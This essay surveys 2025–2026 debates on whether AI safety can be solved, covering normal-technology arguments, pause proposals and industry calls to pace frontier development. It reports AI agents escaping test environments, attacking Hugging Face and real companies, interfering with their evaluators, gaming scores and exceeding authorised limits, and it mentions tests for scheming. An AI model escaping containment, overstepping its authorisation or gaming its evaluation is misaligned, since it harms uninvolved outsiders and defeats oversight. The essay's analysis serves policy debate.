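Crawford (2023), in *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?*, sorts technologies into four levels of safety. Level 1 covers things too dangerous for anyone to use safely, such as the worst pathogens. Trained professionals can safely use level 2 technologies, such as airliners and power stations. Nearly anyone can safely use a level 3 technology, such as a car, perhaps with a licence. Level 4 covers household goods with which hardly anyone could do serious harm. People who want to stop AI development put AI at level 1, while the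 leading companies treat it as level 2 and control access to it. Crawford points out that if AI is at level 2 or 3, people who call it safe and people who call it dangerous can both be right.

In his later chapter on solutionism, Crawford calls the outside organisations that test new models "the Underwriters' Laboratories of AI". Testers checked, for example, whether OpenAI's o1 model would help with a cyberattack, copy itself to another system or scheme against its user. The comparison is generous to AI companies, because manufacturers couldn't control what the original laboratory's inspectors saw. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes the head of the AI company Anthropic on its own safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

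### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can manage AI's dangers much as they managed those of earlier technologies. In slides on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI to transform society over decades. On preparedness for catastrophic risks, he says that "we have work to do but we're on track." So he thinks people can solve the problem, mainly because they will have plenty of time.

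Companies have often cut corners on safety to beat their rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor cite steamboats, mines and meatpacking, where this stopped once regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. They think self-driving cars show this approach working again. Waymo was cautious and now leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that the approach has worked less well for social media, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble social media.

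"AI as Normal Technology" argues that most defences against deliberate misuse should be placed outside the AI system. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email, and companies that sell biological materials can screen their customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its developers' intentions, a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but better measurements later almost ruled out an impact. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no measurement we could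 make today would show whether it will happen.

The distinction is real, but it justifies measuring the risk, not worrying less about it. Before astronomers had the measurements, a 2 per cent chance of an asteroid impact was as alarming as any other 2 per cent chance. They also had seven years' warning, whereas AI researchers may have to build a system to find out whether it is dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give an unproven system much power. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would be immediately shut down and redesigned, long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They also treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect it.

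*AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit harm and recover from it. Most of its proposals, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be. But it also favours open models and competition among developers, and acknowledges that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. It opposes restricting powerful AI to a few companies because the knowledge needed to build it has already spread, and because a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who depends on it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "normal" was never meant to imply that adapting would be easy.

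The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. The most important weakness in the normal-technology argument is that slow adoption delays only the dangers that arise from adoption. A system could be dangerous while its developer runs it at full strength, even if hospitals take ten years to trust it.

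### Followers of Deutsch

Although Crawford relies on Deutsch elsewhere, they differ on AI. In *The Beginning of Infinity* and later essays, Deutsch argues that human minds are universal: given enough time and memory, people can understand anything that any mind could. A true artificial mind would therefore be a person, perhaps a much faster one, and not something as far above us as we are above ants. Writers who follow him, such as the podcaster Brett Hall, conclude that the usual account of superintelligence makes no sense, because it describes a mind creative enough to outwit everyone but unable to question a goal such as making paperclips.

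On this view there is no special alignment problem. People would have to persuade an artificial person to behave well, as they do with their children, and would also have to defend themselves against bad people with powerful tools. Deutsch and his followers are not complacent in Crawford's sense, because they argue for their position instead of ignoring the risk. They also don't deny that AI could do harm in the wrong hands.

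However, the argument addresses fewer of the risks than its supporters suggest. A system can do damage without being a person, as computer viruses do, if it is poorly controlled and good at something dangerous. Even between persons, a large enough difference in speed could decide a conflict. If today's systems lack creativity in Deutsch's sense, as he has long maintained about AI, then evidence that they evade control points to a danger his argument doesn't address.

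### Advocates of a halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories wanted governments to keep the ban until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for developing it. *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*, a newsletter on AI safety, reported more than 50,000 signatures.

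In 2026, the AI Futures Project, headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed in *AI 2040: Plan A* that the United States and China temporarily pause the most advanced research. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues were "not exactly de-growthers", but that people had to avoid the risks to get the benefits.

A ban with conditions for lifting it, or a temporary pause, makes sense only if people might eventually solve the problem. Campaigners for these measures accept that the problem can be solved in principle, but deny that it can be solved in time at the present pace. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the same view, and think developers won't get a second attempt at aligning a superintelligence.

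Those who call for a halt to AI development are also proposing a solution, and it has to work in time. A treaty that takes fifteen years to negotiate is of as little use as an alignment method that takes that long to find. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". He was writing after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres, which he expected would crash the AI market. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more sympathetic, but says the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries.

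### Toner's attempt to keep both

Helen Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. In *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI* (2025), an essay on her website, she borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Dynamists welcome an open-ended future in which people experiment and correct errors, while stasists want someone to control its direction. Toner notices that many AI safety proposals lean towards stasis because they give a few companies or officials power over everyone else. She shares the worry about superhuman AI but wants to address it in ways that leave people free to experiment.

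Her most concrete proposal is to use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the period after a leading company first builds a system with a dangerous ability, when others usually can't afford to copy it. Trying to prevent the ability from ever spreading would require more and more surveillance, so she would use that time to prepare. If the most advanced systems could help someone design a virus, for example, governments might have a year or two to tighten screening of DNA orders before cheaper systems could do the same.

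This idea is solutionist, and it addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about restrictions without assuming that the danger will arrive slowly. It works only if the preparations take less time than the ability takes to spread. It also does nothing for people harmed by a leading company's own system before release, as happened in the summer of 2026. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, wrote that the episode exposed "a huge blind spot in AI policy".

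### Systems under test that reached outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a closed test of their abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, the agents also tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concluded in a *Brief independent investigation* in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

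Anthropic's model Claude similarly got out of a supposedly sealed test environment and entered the systems of three real companies. Digital Trends also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has since documented more unauthorised actions online by models from both developers.

These incidents are strong evidence that the companies' precautions were inadequate at the time. An AI company's test can harm people who never agreed to take part, whereas Underwriters Laboratories could burn a toaster without endangering people in other buildings. The incidents also count against placing AI comfortably at Crawford's level 2, since the people involved were trained professionals using their own systems. But a few accidents don't prove that professionals can never use AI safely, since trained pilots sometimes crash airliners too.

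The hacks are weaker evidence about whether the problem can be solved. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, allows that they might come from uncontrollable technology or from negligence, and says the difference doesn't matter for his argument. It does matter for solutionists, because companies know how to correct negligence. If the agents were optimizing for a score at the expense of the task, they were obeying the letter of a goal, a failure Crawford had already described and one researchers can at least study.

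The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued in 1984 that when the parts of a system interact in complicated ways and failures spread quickly, some serious accidents, which he called normal, are bound to happen however careful people are. He thought nuclear power so prone to them that people should give it up. Anyone who sees the July attack as a normal accident in this sense should expect more like it.

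The companies did respond. In September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits its users had authorised. OpenAI found bad behaviour and held the system back, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But it also means that OpenAI couldn't yet fix the model to its own satisfaction, and that the newest system wasn't under reliable control even after a summer of warnings.

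Officials had intervened earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. So governments could act within weeks on a particular model, even if they couldn't agree on a policy for all models.

### AI systems as safety researchers

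The year's most encouraging evidence that AI safety problems can be solved came from an Anthropic study in August. AI systems worked as automated alignment researchers and mitigated ten targeted kinds of bad behaviour in models. Anthropic compared their work with that of 28 human researchers.

This is the kind of experiment Aaronson's point called for, one that uses data instead of analogies. If automated researchers can do such work at scale, the supply of safety research will no longer depend on how many people universities can train. The experiment also makes Crawford's talk of a golden age look more reasonable than it did when he gave the interview.

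But a target failure is one that somebody has already noticed and chosen. Finding a remedy is easier when researchers know what to remove and can measure whether it has gone. The study therefore provides little evidence about failures nobody has noticed, or about a system that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Mitigating a failure can also reduce it without removing it. Finally, a company that relies on AI researchers has to trust their results, and it will be most tempted to do so when the work has become too fast or too difficult for people to check.

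Automation speeds up dangerous progress as well. Suppose that at today's pace researchers need six years to learn how to control a kind of AI system that companies can build in four. The system will exist for two years before anyone knows how to control it. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of work, the research takes three years and the system takes two, which still leaves a gap of one year. To close it, the companies must either speed up safety research more than everything else or spend an extra year building the system.

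### Pacing the frontier

More than a thousand people in the AI industry reached a similar conclusion in July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison, a programmer who follows the industry, later counted 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They feared that companies under heavy competitive pressure would soon use AI to automate much of their research.

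Frontier lab employees made a modest request in their open letter. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise reads the letter as a request to prepare a mechanism, not to change the pace immediately.

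Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the AI companies went to the government. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but would be at a disadvantage if it did so alone, so they all carry on, like Hardin's herders adding cows. A rule would change this only if companies could check that the others were obeying it, so they need tools for verifying compliance as well as promises to comply.

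In September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety is no longer enough and that companies must improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues this because AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly aligned agents might do if they were more capable. He thought such agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

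His plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators continuing access to its work, similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Evaluators who work inside a company would be far closer to Underwriters Laboratories' factory inspectors than the outside testers Crawford had in mind.

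Amodei thought the 2023 call for a six-month pause was premature. Ball reports him saying that studying alignment on the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This answers the objection that a slowdown would also slow safety research by depriving it of better systems to study. If researchers still have plenty to learn from existing systems, they can keep working at full speed while the companies wait. His argument implies that the best time to slow down is after systems become worth studying and before they become too dangerous to correct. Even if that is correct, he could be wrong about when that time is.

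The companies had already stopped some work. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Later in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident of additional safeguards. The pauses show that companies can stop some work for a few weeks even in a race, but each company could restart whenever it chose.

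Some people doubt the companies' motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Romero notes that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing. A slowdown could also protect whichever companies are ahead. But a measure can be sound even if its supporters benefit from it, as the fire insurers showed. Politics is the larger obstacle. Romero reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as slow, comparing them to Tolkien's Treebeard.

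### A concession about time

All of these appeals to slow down share the claim that solutions may not come soon enough at the present speed. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as believing that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at maximum speed "for much longer". Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Both still believe that people can find solutions.

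This fits Crawford's definition of solutionism closely. People noticed a danger, admitted it and proposed work on it before a catastrophe. Crawford praised geneticists for doing so at Asilomar, and in the podcast interview he denied that their eight-month pause had slowed the overall progress of genetic engineering. The same defence could apply to pacing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz relays AI safety writer Daniel Eth's explanation that a pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

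The proposed slowdown fits much less well with the rest of what Crawford has said. He opposes a general slowdown, and this one would cover the most advanced work in a whole field, with no fixed end. He also expected safety work to keep up because people had become more proactive, and he told researchers at the frontier that it was up to them to judge when a technology was ready. In 2026 many of those researchers judged that AI would soon no longer be ready, and said they couldn't act on that judgment by themselves. They seem to have partly accepted the responsibility Crawford urged on them, but competition left them too little power to act on it. They turned to governments for prevention, a job he mostly leaves to technologists.

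So the call for pacing is solutionist, and it concedes the critics' point about time. It doesn't concede Pi's objection that safety researchers ask how to build general AI and not whether to build it, since the companies still intend to build it.

In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and societies do. He now wants legislation with at least five elements, including a speed limit. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, written in December, Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he thinks Amodei merely asserts that good management and moderate caution will be enough for later ones. He also points out that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence, which encourages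 others to race.

Mowshowitz is right that the claim needs more support. Risk depends on people's choices, but even the best choices might not make it small. If careful work reduced the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, Amodei would be correct that the odds weren't fixed, but most people would still refuse to take the risk.

"A year or two" is at least a quantity, like the dates in Crookes's speech, so people can check later whether it was enough. They will also need to know what researchers must achieve before the companies speed up again. The campaigners for a ban on superintelligence named scientific consensus and public support, which are demanding but rather vague conditions. OpenAI's condition for resuming training in September was its own confidence in its safeguards. Embedded evaluators would give outsiders better evidence for judging whether such confidence was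 justified, though access alone wouldn't let them hold a model back.
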